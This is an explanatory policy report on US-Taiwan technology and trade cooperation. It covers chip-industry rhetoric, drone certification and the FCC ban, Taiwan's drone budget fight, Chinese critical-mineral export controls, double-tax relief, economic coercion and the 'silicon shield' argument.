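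Taiwan's government supported its chip industry with public money and research, and an American critic could reasonably call that an unfair advantage. In its January fact sheet, the Commerce Department makes a version of this argument, blaming foreign industrial policies for distorting trade. But it also blames "the Washington establishment" for letting the industry move offshore, and it does not accuse Taiwan of theft. In July an American scholar rejected the claim that Taiwan "took" the industry and described the two sides as partners in chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026).

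In the legislature on 28 October, KMT legislator Hung Meng-kai asked Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, why the ministry had made no formal reply to Trump's remarks and whether they showed the mutual respect that a partnership requires. Lin answered that anyone who read Trump's words carefully would find him a little frustrated, or a little envious of Taiwan, because the United States could have developed the industry itself. This account comes from Huanqiu, the website of China's state-run *Global Times*, which cited Taiwan's *United Daily News* and quoted at length Taiwanese social media users who mocked the answer.

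Lin's reply avoided a quarrel with a president who could still decide the tariff on Taiwan's most important export, but it left the accusation largely unanswered. At a press conference the same day, Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, was asked about the subject and accused Taiwan's ruling party of selling out the island's best industries to win American support for independence.

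## What does the drone cooperation involve?

The drone cooperation is mainly an effort to open the American market to Taiwanese drones and parts by certifying that they are secure and free of Chinese components. The two governments discussed ways to certify them at the January talks. On the same day, Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) agreed to test drones in Taiwan for Green UAS, a certification programme run by the US-based Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI). American and Taiwanese companies have also made their own production deals, and Taiwan's legislature spent much of 2026 arguing over how to pay for military drones.

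Chinese firms dominate the drone market. DJI alone has roughly 70% of it worldwide, according to Kessler in *Can Taiwan Build Drones*. Section 848, a US law, bars the Pentagon from using certain foreign-made drones, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026). Federal agencies, police forces and utilities are also moving away from drones they consider a security risk, and American factories will need time to make enough replacements. An analyst quoted in C4ISRNet's *The US usually sells weapons to Taiwan* (2026) said Taiwan's biggest appeal is the absence of China from the supply chain.

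In 2025, President Lai told a Japanese broadcaster that Taiwan was building drones first for national security and then for industrial development. The two aims partly support each other. Taiwan's home market is small, and export orders could keep factories running that would supply the military in a war. But the aims can also conflict, because an army wants the best drone it can get soon, while an industry ministry may prefer a weaker one because a local firm makes it.

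### A small industry growing fast

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | About NT$5 billion | NT$12.9 billion ($408 million) | Not yet available |
| Value of exports | $4.4 million | $93 million | $147 million (January to April) |
| Drones exported | 3,472 | 122,726 | 191,373 (January to June) |

The values are government figures from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan targets 100,000 monthly drone output, export growth* (2026) and *Taiwan pushes for role in non-China drone supply chains*. The unit numbers come from Focus Taiwan's *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026), which summarises a September 2026 report by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a government-funded think tank in Taipei.

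Exports made up less than a quarter of the industry's output by value in 2025. But by number, Taiwan exported most of the drones it made, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026). The exported drones, which averaged about $760 each, must therefore be mostly small and cheap, while the more expensive military products stay in Taiwan.

Taiwan's drone production and export figures are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 Chiou Chyou-huey, the economy ministry official in charge of industrial development, put Taiwan's capacity at about 15,000 drones a month. Yet exports alone averaged almost 32,000 a month in the first half of the year. The ministry may be leaving out some makers or types of drone, or the customs figures may include kits. Chiou expects capacity to exceed 100,000 a month by 2030, with more than half of output exported.

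Even after this growth, Taiwan is a minor exporter. China exported $3.1 billion worth of drones in 2025, the Stimson Center notes, about 33 times as much as Taiwan.

The main customers for Taiwan's drones are Poland, the Czech Republic and the United States, and large orders also came from the Middle East in 2026. Cathy Fang, who wrote the DSET report, warned that part of the European demand depends on the war in Ukraine. She found little evidence that any foreign government except the American one had bought the drones. Taiwan could lose much of its export business if the war ended, which gives its drone makers another reason to want American customers.

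### Green UAS and Blue UAS

AUVSI launched Green UAS in 2023 for commercial drones whose buyers want proof of security but do not need the Pentagon's approval. Assessors look at four areas, according to Route Fifty's *Drone cybersecurity assessment program launches* (2023):

- the manufacturer's own protection against hacking
- the security of the drone and its devices
- remote operation and connectivity
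- the supply chain, including where components come from

A drone skips the remote operation check if its maker wants to go on to seek a place on the Pentagon's list, according to HSToday's *AUVSI Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program for Commercial Drones*.

AUVSI later split the programme into two tiers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers* describes "Green UAS Cleared" as a quick check of component origins, foreign ownership and cybersecurity, and "Green UAS Certified" as the full assessment.

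Blue UAS is the Pentagon's list of approved drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, started it in 2020, and the Defense Contract Management Agency now maintains it. A companion list covers approved components and software.

The two programmes are designed to overlap. In July 2025 AUVSI announced that a full Green UAS certification met all the Blue UAS requirements then in force, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*. The Pentagon still decides what goes on its list, so a Green certificate covers most of the paperwork for a Blue listing but does not guarantee one.

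A Green certificate lets a maker show commercial and other non-defence customers that its drone has passed an outside check. A Blue listing opens sales to the US military and qualifies a drone for the catalogues from which other federal agencies buy, though neither the certificate nor the listing obliges anyone to place an order.

### What ITRI can assess in Taiwan

Under the January agreement, ITRI became the first Green UAS assessor outside the United States. It can run cybersecurity tests and technical evaluations in Taiwan, but AUVSI keeps the supply chain review in the United States. AUVSI's president, Michael Robbins, said the arrangement would maintain a "centralized and consistent supply chain trust process" there, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's ITRI joins top global program as cybersecurity assessor* (2026).

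This is a sensible way to divide the work. Drones are easier to test near the factory, where the people who designed them can fix faults. The supply chain review requires judging who owns a supplier and where its parts really come from. American buyers might doubt ITRI's judgement on this because its government sponsors want Taiwan's drone industry to succeed.

The service opened on 4 June 2026, more than four months after the signing. At the launch in Taipei, ITRI signed a memorandum on testing with the state-backed Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC), according to *ITRI becomes Green UAS evaluation body under U.S. drone program* (Chung and Lin, 2026). *AIDC First to Apply for Green UAS Certification* (Jiang, 2026) reports that AIDC was also the first company to submit a drone.

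### The American ban on new foreign models

Five weeks before the January talks, the United States made it much harder for Taiwanese drone makers to enter its market. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio equipment, put all foreign-made drones on its Covered List of products that threaten national security. New models on the list cannot get FCC authorisation, so companies generally cannot import or sell them in the United States. Models the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, as Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* explains.

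The ban does not distinguish between Taiwan and China. It also applies to "critical components" made abroad, including flight controllers, cameras, motors, batteries and communications equipment. Taiwan hopes to sell many of these parts to American drone makers.

The FCC has since added exemptions, which it updated in a notice of 21 July 2026. The FCC (2026) now exempts:

- drones and components on the Blue UAS lists, until 1 January 2028
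- products that meet the "Buy American" standard, also until 1 January 2028
- products with a "conditional approval" from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security
- toy drones

Green UAS is not on this list, so a new Taiwanese drone with only a Green certificate would still be subject to the FCC's ban. According to McNabb (2026), in *Taiwan’s Green UAS Milestone Highlights a Potential Path*, Robbins has described the programme as a route to a Blue UAS listing and as already exempting products from the ban. It is a route to a Blue listing, but it exempts only products that go on to get that listing or qualify in some other way.

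An applicant can get conditional approval without a Blue listing, but it must disclose its owners, list the origin of every component and submit a plan with dates for starting or expanding manufacturing in the United States. The approval lasts only as long as the company follows the plan. In effect, Washington is offering drone makers a deal similar to the one it offered Taiwan's chip companies, with access to American customers in return for building factories in the United States.

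By 21 July, 15 companies had conditional approvals for drones or drone components. They included Austrian, Hungarian and Swiss firms but apparently no Taiwanese one. Taiwanese origin does not seem to be the obstacle, because Taiwan's Sercomm and Gemtek had won approvals for internet routers, which are under a similar ban. Taiwan's drone makers may not have applied, or may not have been ready to commit to an American plant. But long certification times and other rules abroad are pushing some of them towards local production and joint ventures, according to *Foreign drone certification rules push Taiwan firms toward JVs* (Liao, 2026).

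### One flight controller's route to an American buyer

Makers, including Taiwanese companies, can enter a component for certification without a whole drone. DH Research, for example, announced that it had entered its A2 flight controller for Green UAS testing. A flight controller is the small computer that reads a drone's sensors and adjusts its motors.

The company would first need documents that list every part in the controller, prove where each one came from, and show how the company protects data and software updates. Small suppliers often struggle to produce these documents because no customer has asked for them before.

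ITRI's engineers could then test the controller in Taiwan, presumably by looking for ways to install false software or intercept its communications. AUVSI would review the supply chain evidence in the United States. A Chinese processor could cause the application to fail at that stage, even if the controller had done well in the laboratory.

With a Green certificate, the company could apply to have the controller added to the Pentagon's list of approved components. If listed, the controller would be exempt from the FCC's ban until 2028, and an American manufacturer could build it into drones for military or civilian customers.

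The controller could also reach American buyers without a Blue listing if it were part of a drone that meets the Buy American standard. Such a drone must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of its cost. A $100 Taiwanese controller in a $1,000 drone would be well within the foreign share. A complete drone made in Taiwan could not qualify this way, so the American rules favour Taiwanese parts over Taiwanese drones.

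### Certified products and joint production since January

In September 2025, before the January talks, Thunder Tiger's Overkill attack drone became the first Taiwanese drone to win Blue UAS approval, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan-Made Drones and Unmanned Boats Go on Show in Washington Expo*.

By early December there was no public sign that any product tested through the new ITRI route had received a Green certificate. In June, DIGITIMES's *Taiwan drones advance to Green UAS certification, accelerate US market push* had predicted a "major milestone" in the second half of 2026. Six months is not long for a new testing service, and AIDC's application may still be under review.

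More Taiwanese companies are preparing to apply for the Blue UAS list. *Taiwan Drones Weekly News Roundup* (Li, 2026) reported that twelve completed training for it on 13 August. An American assessor took them through company registration, the Pentagon's procedures and proof of where components come from. Shares in one of the twelve, Jiin Ming Industrial, which used to specialise in stamping metal parts, rose by as much as 7.58% that day on the news.

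Business between companies has moved faster than certification. Shield AI, an American maker of autonomous drones, got less than 1% of the materials and components in its aircraft from Taiwan in 2024 and 16% in 2026, the company's Maximilian Chen said in September. It needed only about six weeks to integrate its piloting software with Thunder Tiger's equipment. Another American firm, AeroVironment, has bought more than $20 million worth of Taiwanese parts over three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. defense firms increase Taiwan sourcing for autonomous systems* (2026).

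Joint weapons projects are also under way. In February 2026 Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, successfully tested an attack drone developed with the American company Kratos, though Taiwan's military has not yet bought it. The institute also plans to make Anduril's low-cost Barracuda-500 cruise missile in Taiwan. Li counted four "firsts" in joint production in one month in summer 2026, but at least one, involving Taiwan's Mighty Hornet I attack drone, was still a preliminary agreement.

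The dialogue deserves little direct credit for these deals. Shield AI set up its Taiwan office in 2025, and AeroVironment's purchases also began before the January talks. Government support could still affect how far such projects go. The Stimson Center sees strong backing in the State Department and parts of Congress, but is less sure of President Trump, who wants defence production at home and may not welcome a new dependence on Taiwan. It suggests that Taiwanese firms could make drones for the US military in American plants and drones for other buyers in their Taiwanese factories.

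### The budget dispute in Taipei

Taiwan's main parties all say they want a larger drone industry, but they disagree about how to pay for it and who should control the money. The dispute has delayed orders from Taiwan's own military, which could be the industry's most important customer.

In October 2025, Taiwan's government planned to buy 48,750 military drones by 2027, and in January 2026 it raised the goal to about 200,000. It sought the money through a special defence budget, but in May the opposition majority passed a smaller version that covered only American arms. This version capped spending at NT$780 billion, compared with the NT$1.25 trillion the government had requested, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion*.

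In June the cabinet tried again with a special budget of NT$210 billion over six years for drones and unmanned boats alone. It would have paid for 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 small explosive boats, according to The Online Citizen's *Executive Yuan approves NT$210 billion special bill to procure domestic drones* (2026).

The opposition rejected that bill too and passed its own on 27 August, by 60 votes to 50. According to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026), the act allows NT$240 billion over six years, more than the cabinet had asked for. But the government must request about NT$40 billion of it each year in the ordinary budget. In a late compromise, the opposition agreed to include the three types of equipment the defence ministry wanted.

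The KMT argued that yearly budgets would let the military buy in stages and avoid drones that were out of date on delivery. A six-year order does carry that risk, because drone designs change quickly. But a special budget could also pay for purchases in batches, so the need for updated designs is not enough reason to prefer yearly budgets.

Trust seems to matter more. Kessler reports that the opposition suspects the government of wanting to steer money to friendly firms, and that many observers think the opposition also wants to make the ruling party look incompetent. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, in turn, is suspicious of the national drone committee that the act creates. The cabinet must choose the committee's members from nominees of the parties in the legislature, and one ruling-party legislator called this "sugar-coated poison" because Beijing might obtain secrets through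 it.

Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) say the yearly votes could slow military purchases. The votes also make investment riskier, because a company might build a factory for a six-year order and legislators might then withhold the money in the second year.

The ordinary 2026 budget did give the industry some certainty. The legislature passed it on 14 August, after a record 266-day delay, with NT$63.4 billion for drone development and purchases across the government. The KMT had threatened to cut that sum by 70% but dropped the idea after finding no overlap between the programmes, as Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026) reported.

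*Taiwan drone makers pursue dual-track growth on domestic defense orders* (Liao, 2026) reports that the cabinet has since countersigned the drone act and that the first tenders could come by the end of 2026. Kessler wrote that the act itself would take effect six months after passage, in early 2027.

### Higher prices and Chinese materials

Sceptics say that drones from Taiwan's "non-red" supply chain, which is meant to exclude Chinese parts and suppliers, cost more and still depend on China. Both criticisms have some merit.

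The Stimson Center agrees that avoiding Chinese parts makes Taiwanese drones more expensive. It expects the price gap to shrink as factories grow, and suggests temporary subsidies until then. Chiou concedes that China has a large price advantage in consumer drones, but says the gap is narrower for military-grade models, whose buyers care more about reliability, autonomous flight and resistance to jamming. He gave no prices, but foreign customers bought more than 120,000 Taiwanese drones in 2025, when Chinese ones were widely available, which gives his claim some support. Some of those customers were supplying a war, however, and peacetime customers may be less willing to pay extra.

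There is stronger evidence that Taiwan's drone makers depend on China. DSET found that they still get most of their battery cells and rare-earth magnets there. The magnets go into motors, so even a motor made in Taiwan may contain Chinese material. TaiwanPlus reported that the Overkill's motors and electronics are all Taiwanese, but that does not establish where the magnets came from. DSET wants Taiwan to extend its sourcing rules from components to the materials inside them.

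Trent Emeneker, who used to lead Blue UAS at the Defense Innovation Unit, considers batteries, magnets and rare earths especially hard to replace because new suppliers would need their own mines and refineries. Buyers can use a certificate to check where a drone's parts come from, but manufacturers would still need a source of magnets outside China.

Taiwan also buys important drone technology from other foreign suppliers. DSET lists chips for flight control, communications, and positioning and imaging, as well as software for flying the drone and planning its missions. The economy ministry has approved NT$326 million for seven projects to develop Taiwanese versions. In November it agreed to subsidise a plan by Thunder Tiger and two partners to use 11 domestic chips in an AI drone, according to DIGITIMES (2026). Chiou said in April that Taiwan expected that by March 2027 it would be able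 to make the critical components it now imports, according to Focus Taiwan. However, DSET expects some replacements to take two to three years to test and mass-produce.

An American defence executive told Kessler that Taiwan would do better to sell parts such as airframes and camera mounts to foreign drone makers than to compete with them in selling finished drones. The American rules also favour selling parts, and more than 20 Taiwanese firms already supply Skydio and Anduril, two large American drone makers. But parts suppliers have less control over their future. At a forum in Taipei in August, Asad Badruddin of AUVSI's California chapter warned that a customer can easily replace a company that only quotes a price for 10,000 motors. He advised Taiwanese suppliers to ask what the motors are for and help design the product.

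## What can the two sides do about minerals, double taxation and economic coercion?

Double taxation should be the easiest problem to reduce, because the US House of Representatives has passed a relief bill and only the Senate and the president still have to act. Minerals will take much longer, because China dominates supply, and new mines and refineries take years to build. The United States has offered Taiwan mostly letters and statements against economic coercion. The January talks also covered projects in third countries and investment screening, but these have produced few public results so far.

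### Why chipmakers need gallium, germanium and rare earths

Ordinary processors consist mostly of silicon, but some chips need other materials. Gallium compounds suit high-frequency electronics and can turn electricity into light, so manufacturers use them in telecommunications and defence chips, lasers and LEDs. They have no effective substitute in many defence uses, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre and infrared lenses, but some chipmakers also use germane, a gas made from it, according to the Survey's *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, matter more to chipmaking machines, which contain rare-earth magnets, than to the chips themselves.

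China produced 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium in 2025 and is the leading producer of germanium, for which no reliable world total exists. It also mined 69% of the world's rare earths (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes), according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). Taiwan gets more than 95% of its rare earth imports from China, the Australia New Zealand Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan told the Taipei Times.

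TSMC keeps enough critical materials for 12 to 24 months and buys through European and Japanese intermediaries. But those suppliers ultimately depend on material refined in China, according to AmCham Taiwan's *The Business Case for Recycling Rare Earths and Critical Minerals Strengthens* (2026).

### China's export controls

| Chinese control | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
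| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Controls on seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force, with general licences for selected exporters |
| Wider controls, including five more rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

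Beijing suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for a year in November 2025, under a trade deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the rare earth extension, which also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported the gallium extension.

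Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the timing roughly matched the current US-China trade truce. A Chinese researcher in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the second extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also leaves American buyers unsure of their supply after January.

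The ban raised the price of gallium but did not cut off American buyers. Although the ban was in force for most of 2025, US imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, and the average price rose by about 30%. Some of that metal may have come from China through other countries. Germanium became much scarcer. China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025. The European price rose from $3,150 to $5,380 per kilogram between January and October 2025.

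Taiwan was also affected, as Chinese germanium exports to the island fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. The suspension of the gallium and germanium ban applies to sales to the United States, so Taiwanese buyers still need ordinary Chinese licences. Buying through a third country may also become riskier. *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system* (Gao, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry added whistleblower channels and penalties for evading its controls in June 2026.

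### What refining could supply

Taiwan has no significant rare earth deposits, so it plans to refine material from elsewhere. A week after the January talks, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that within three years Taiwan would build a pilot production line that could meet about half of domestic demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan plans rare earth pilot-scale production line* (2026). Kung said the United States was willing to help Taiwan obtain raw materials, and that American officials had suggested copying the model in partner countries once it matured.

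It is unclear how many tonnes "half" of Taiwan's consumption would be. Arab News reported that Kung put consumption at 1,500 tonnes a year, rising to 2,000, which would make the target about 1,000 tonnes. But the Taipei Times reported that the economy ministry's goal for 2030 is 1,500 tonnes of recovered material, or one-third of consumption, which implies total consumption of 4,500 tonnes. The Australia New Zealand chamber estimates imports at 3,000 tonnes. The sources may be counting different things, such as pure metals and finished magnets. If the highest figure is right, a 1,000-tonne line would meet 22% of demand.

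The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, far more than Taiwan needs by any of these estimates. But American mines produce mainly light rare earths, while Taiwanese industry has more use for heavy ones, as Hsu Ming-hong, the head of Taiwan's mining agency, told the Taipei Times. Heavy rare earths withstand heat better, but they can make up as little as 0.01% of an ore deposit, compared with 2% to more than 10% for light ones. Hsu's agency planned to inspect deposits in Texas, Wyoming and California in the second half of 2026. It does not appear to have published any findings yet.

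American ore could still supply neodymium, a light rare earth used in strong magnets. But the United States is refining more of its own output. Its production of rare earth compounds and metals doubled in 2025 to 8,900 tonnes, while its exports of ores and compounds fell from 37,500 tonnes to 14,000. It may therefore have less ore to export by the time Taiwan's line is ready. Experts cited in TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Looks at Refining US Rare Earths Amid Supply Push* doubted that Taiwan could refine even a third of its needs by 2030.

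### What recycling could supply

Taiwan is good at collecting electronic waste. Armin Ibitz, a professor in Kaohsiung, told AmCham Taiwan that the collection rate is around 80%, helped by small payments to people who hand in old devices. Recovering the metals is harder. Jan Giese of Tradium, a German rare earths importer, said that magnets sit deep inside equipment, the quantities are still small and much of the scrap goes to China. Taiwan also exports many of the batteries it collects.

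ITRI has refined material containing about 5% rare earths to a purity of 99.9% and planned to start transferring the technology to companies in 2026. But in October 2025, the Taiwanese fact-checking group MyGoPen reported that the project had no clearly verifiable commercial results.

Factory scrap is probably a better early source than old phones because it is cleaner and easier to collect. In the United States, Schnebele found no gallium being recovered from used products, but one New York plant recovers substantial amounts from scrap left over from making devices. Taiwan's factories should produce a good deal of similar scrap.

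Taiwan's legislature passed two recycling laws in June 2026 that give this industry a fuller legal basis, according to DIGITIMES. The economy ministry is also supporting six projects on uses of critical minerals, including motors without heavy rare earths, the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times reported in September. Such motors would avoid the mismatch with American ore.

Recycling and refining could make Taiwan's stocks last longer in a crisis, but they are unlikely to replace Chinese supply within a few years. The Stimson Center notes that Japan has spent about 15 years reducing its own dependence. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but Chinese producers can make 1.6 million kilograms a year and made only 900,000 in 2025. They could use the spare capacity to push down prices and drive newcomers out. Washington and Taipei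 may therefore help most by promising to buy from new suppliers even when Chinese metal is cheaper.

The worst shortage of a chipmaking material in 2026 began in Qatar, which supplied 34% of the world's helium until the war in Iran forced it to halt production in the spring. Chip plants use helium, an inert gas, to prevent unwanted reactions during production. The United States can help Taiwan more with helium than with heavy rare earths because it is a large helium producer itself.

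### How the two tax systems overlap

The United States cannot conclude an ordinary tax treaty with Taiwan because it makes such treaties, which need Senate approval, only with states it recognises. The US Treasury has instead supported a tax agreement between AIT and TECRO, according to NTD's *President Lai Seeks Taiwan–US Tax Relief, Deeper Tech Ties*. Taiwan has tax agreements with 34 other countries, Taiwan News reports, and the United States has treaties or similar arrangements with more than 60 jurisdictions. Taiwan is the largest US trading partner without such an arrangement.

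The United States charges a Taiwanese company's American subsidiary 21% federal corporate tax on its profits, then withholds 30% of any dividend it pays to its parent, the standard rate for foreign owners without a treaty. Taiwan taxes the dividend at 20%, but gives a credit for the US withholding tax, up to the amount of its own tax. The relief bill would cut the US withholding rate to 10% for a company that owns at least a tenth of the subsidiary, and to 15% for most other shareholders.

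| | Now | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the US subsidiary | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| US corporate tax (21%) | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Dividend | $79.00 | $79.00 |
| US withholding tax | $23.70 (30%) | $7.90 (10%) |
| Taiwanese tax after the credit | $0 | $7.90 |
| Left for the Taiwanese company | $55.30 | $63.20 |

The total tax would fall from 44.7% of the profit to 36.8%, ignoring US state taxes. The company's main burden today is the high American withholding rate, since the credit already cancels the Taiwanese tax on the dividend. The US government would give up $15.80, half of which the company would keep. The other half would go to Taiwan's treasury, unless Taiwan changed its own rules.

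Taiwanese officials have estimated the current burden at up to 51%. The two American rates, 21% and 30%, add up to that figure, but the second applies only to what remains after the first, so together they take about 45%. State taxes could account for some of the difference.

A company can put off the withholding tax by reinvesting its American profits, so the problem is less urgent for a firm like TSMC while it is still building in Arizona. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, said relief was especially important for smaller firms, according to the Central News Agency. The bill would also help them in other ways. According to RegFollower, the 2024 version included rules on employees' income and on "permanent establishment", under which a foreign firm generally owes tax on business profits only if it has a lasting base in the country. A small supplier could then send engineers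 to Arizona for a few weeks with less risk of a US tax bill.

American investors would benefit as well. Taiwan withholds 21% of their dividends in tax, and the bill grants its relief only if Taiwan provides matching benefits.

### A popular bill stuck in the Senate

Few members of Congress openly oppose double-tax relief. Committees in both chambers backed versions of it in 2023, according to a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In August 2024 the Senate failed to pass a larger tax package that included it. The House passed the current bill, H.R. 33, by 423 votes to 1 in January 2025.

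The Senate version, S. 199, followed on 23 January 2025. The senior Republican and Democrat on each of the finance and foreign relations committees sponsored it, according to Deloitte's *Taiwan tax bill introduced in the Senate* (2025). The bill has not advanced since. In January 2026, shortly before the sixth round, the two chambers' tax committees reportedly tried to add the relief to a spending bill, but congressional leaders refused, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). After the talks, Kung urged the American side to act quickly.

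In July, Taiwan's foreign ministry said H.R. 33 was delayed because one senator objected to all tax bills, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. The ministry also said the bill was so small that it might have to wait for a larger one after the midterm elections. On 17 November, thirteen business groups asked Senate leaders to pass H.R. 33 before the end of the year, in a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published. They noted that the Congressional Budget Office did not expect the bill to increase the deficit.

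The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it. If the Senate does not act by then, the House will have to vote again.

### Chinese trade pressure and the American response

China has repeatedly restricted trade with Taiwan at politically sensitive moments. In March 2021 it stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples, citing pests, when it was by far their largest foreign market. It blocked citrus fruit and some fish in August 2022, while Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, was visiting Taipei. In June 2024, less than a month after President Lai took office, it ended tariff cuts on 134 Taiwanese products. In July 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, including the drone maker AIDC.

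Beijing usually gives a technical or legal reason, and some of the pest complaints may have been genuine. But the timing makes a political motive likely, and Chinese officials openly linked the 2024 tariff decision to the Taiwanese government's position on independence.

In response to China's embargo on Lithuania, the US Export-Import Bank offered up to $600 million in export credit, and Taiwan promised a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in loans. The American credit was for buying American goods, so it did little for Lithuanian firms that had lost Chinese customers.

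For Taiwan itself, the American response has been largely diplomatic support. In June 2026, three US departments sent letters urging governors and business leaders to keep up ties with the island despite Chinese pressure. The letter to governors focused on agriculture, education and trade, and asked them to tell the State Department if Chinese officials objected, according to TaiwanPlus' *Washington Urges US States To Strengthen Taiwan Ties, Resist Chinese Pressure*. Taiwan's foreign ministry counted a similar letter in November 2024 as the third since 2019, Taiwan News reported, so the 2026 letters are at least the fourth set.

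The letters address pressure inside the United States, where a governor might cancel a trade mission after a call from a Chinese consulate. Washington could also learn from governors' reports how common such calls are. But the letters do not help Taiwanese farmers whose fruit China has blocked. After the January talks, the State Department said the two sides had made progress on coercion but did not describe that progress. The two sides have not announced a fund or a promise to buy blocked goods.

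### Projects in third countries

Officials named the Philippines and Latin America as priority regions in January, but no joint US-Taiwanese project in either has become public since. The closest equivalents are Pax Silica's proposed technology hub in the Philippines and its customs trial in Panama. Taiwan has yet to build the rare earth line that Kung suggested copying abroad.

Some Filipinos object to being drawn into a conflict between larger powers. In Bulatlat's *‘We don’t talk about Taiwan’* (2026), Girard Mariano Lopez writes that progressive movements and the mainstream media in the Philippines tend to attribute Pax Silica and the American military presence to rivalry between the United States and China. Lopez argues that both have much to do with Taiwan, noting that some bases open to US forces face the strait between Luzon and the island. He also criticises people who treat Taiwan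 only as an object of competition and forget the people who live there. Manila and Washington say their defence agreement is not aimed at any country.

The Philippine hub has drawn large protests, but there have been no comparable protests in Latin America, where there is less to protest against. The more likely obstacle there is diplomatic, since most governments in the region, including Panama's, recognise Beijing and may not want Taiwanese officials as visible partners. American agencies could lead the projects while Taiwanese companies supply the equipment, though Taiwan would then gain less diplomatically.

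### Investment screening

Both governments review foreign investments that could give a rival access to sensitive technology, and Taiwan also screens its own companies' investments abroad. Cooperation could help when an investor hides its identity. In March 2025, for example, Taiwanese investigators said that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had used a company registered in Samoa to set up in Taiwan and recruit engineers. If the two governments shared such cases, a front company exposed in Taiwan would find it harder to invest in the United States, and vice versa. They have not announced a system for doing so.

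## Do closer technology ties make Taiwan safer?

Closer technology ties probably make Taiwan somewhat safer, because they give the United States more to lose in a war and could help Taiwan hold out under a blockade. But they do not commit the United States to defend Taiwan. In 2026 the State Department called Taiwan a "vital partner", while President Trump held back a $14 billion arms package that Beijing opposed.

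### The silicon shield argument

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. The argument runs as follows:

1. The United States, China and other economies depend on Taiwan's chips.
2. A war would stop the supply.
3. China would suffer from the loss, so it is less likely to attack.
4. If China attacks anyway, the United States will help Taiwan in order to protect its own supply.

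There is strong evidence that other countries depend on Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A war would very likely interrupt the supply. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics found that a US-China conflict over Taiwan could severely limit access to chips for cars, aircraft, phones and AI data centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Taiwan's chip plants run on imported fuel and need Dutch machines and foreign materials, so they could stop even if no missile hit them.

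In a partial blockade, China's coast guard could inspect cargo, letting chips out and fuel in while stopping weapons. Other countries would then have less reason to intervene.

Whether chips deter Beijing is much less certain. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it also did not invade in the decades before TSMC existed. Its leaders may care more about controlling the island than about avoiding an economic loss. American export controls also keep many of the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China has less to lose by invading.

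Chips have not prevented pressure short of war either. Chinese military aircraft flew about 5,448 sorties towards the island in 2025, far more than in the years before 2023, according to the Associated Press article *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026). The count for 2026 was only 2,401 by 12 November. The importance of Taiwan's chips did not fall in 2025 or double in 2026, so it does not explain the rise or the fall in sorties.

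The United States deliberately does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, so American help is also an assumption. A country that depends on a foreign supplier can protect or replace it, and Washington is trying to do some of both. Goldstein (2026) warned in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield could become a trap for the United States. American leaders might also hesitate to fight for chip plants that the fighting could destroy.

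### AI and American dependence

The Stimson Center argued in May 2026 that AI could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield. AI systems need the most advanced chips, and American companies want them too soon to wait for new plants in Arizona. The centre also expects US interests to become more closely tied to Taiwan's as American and Taiwanese firms invest more in each other.

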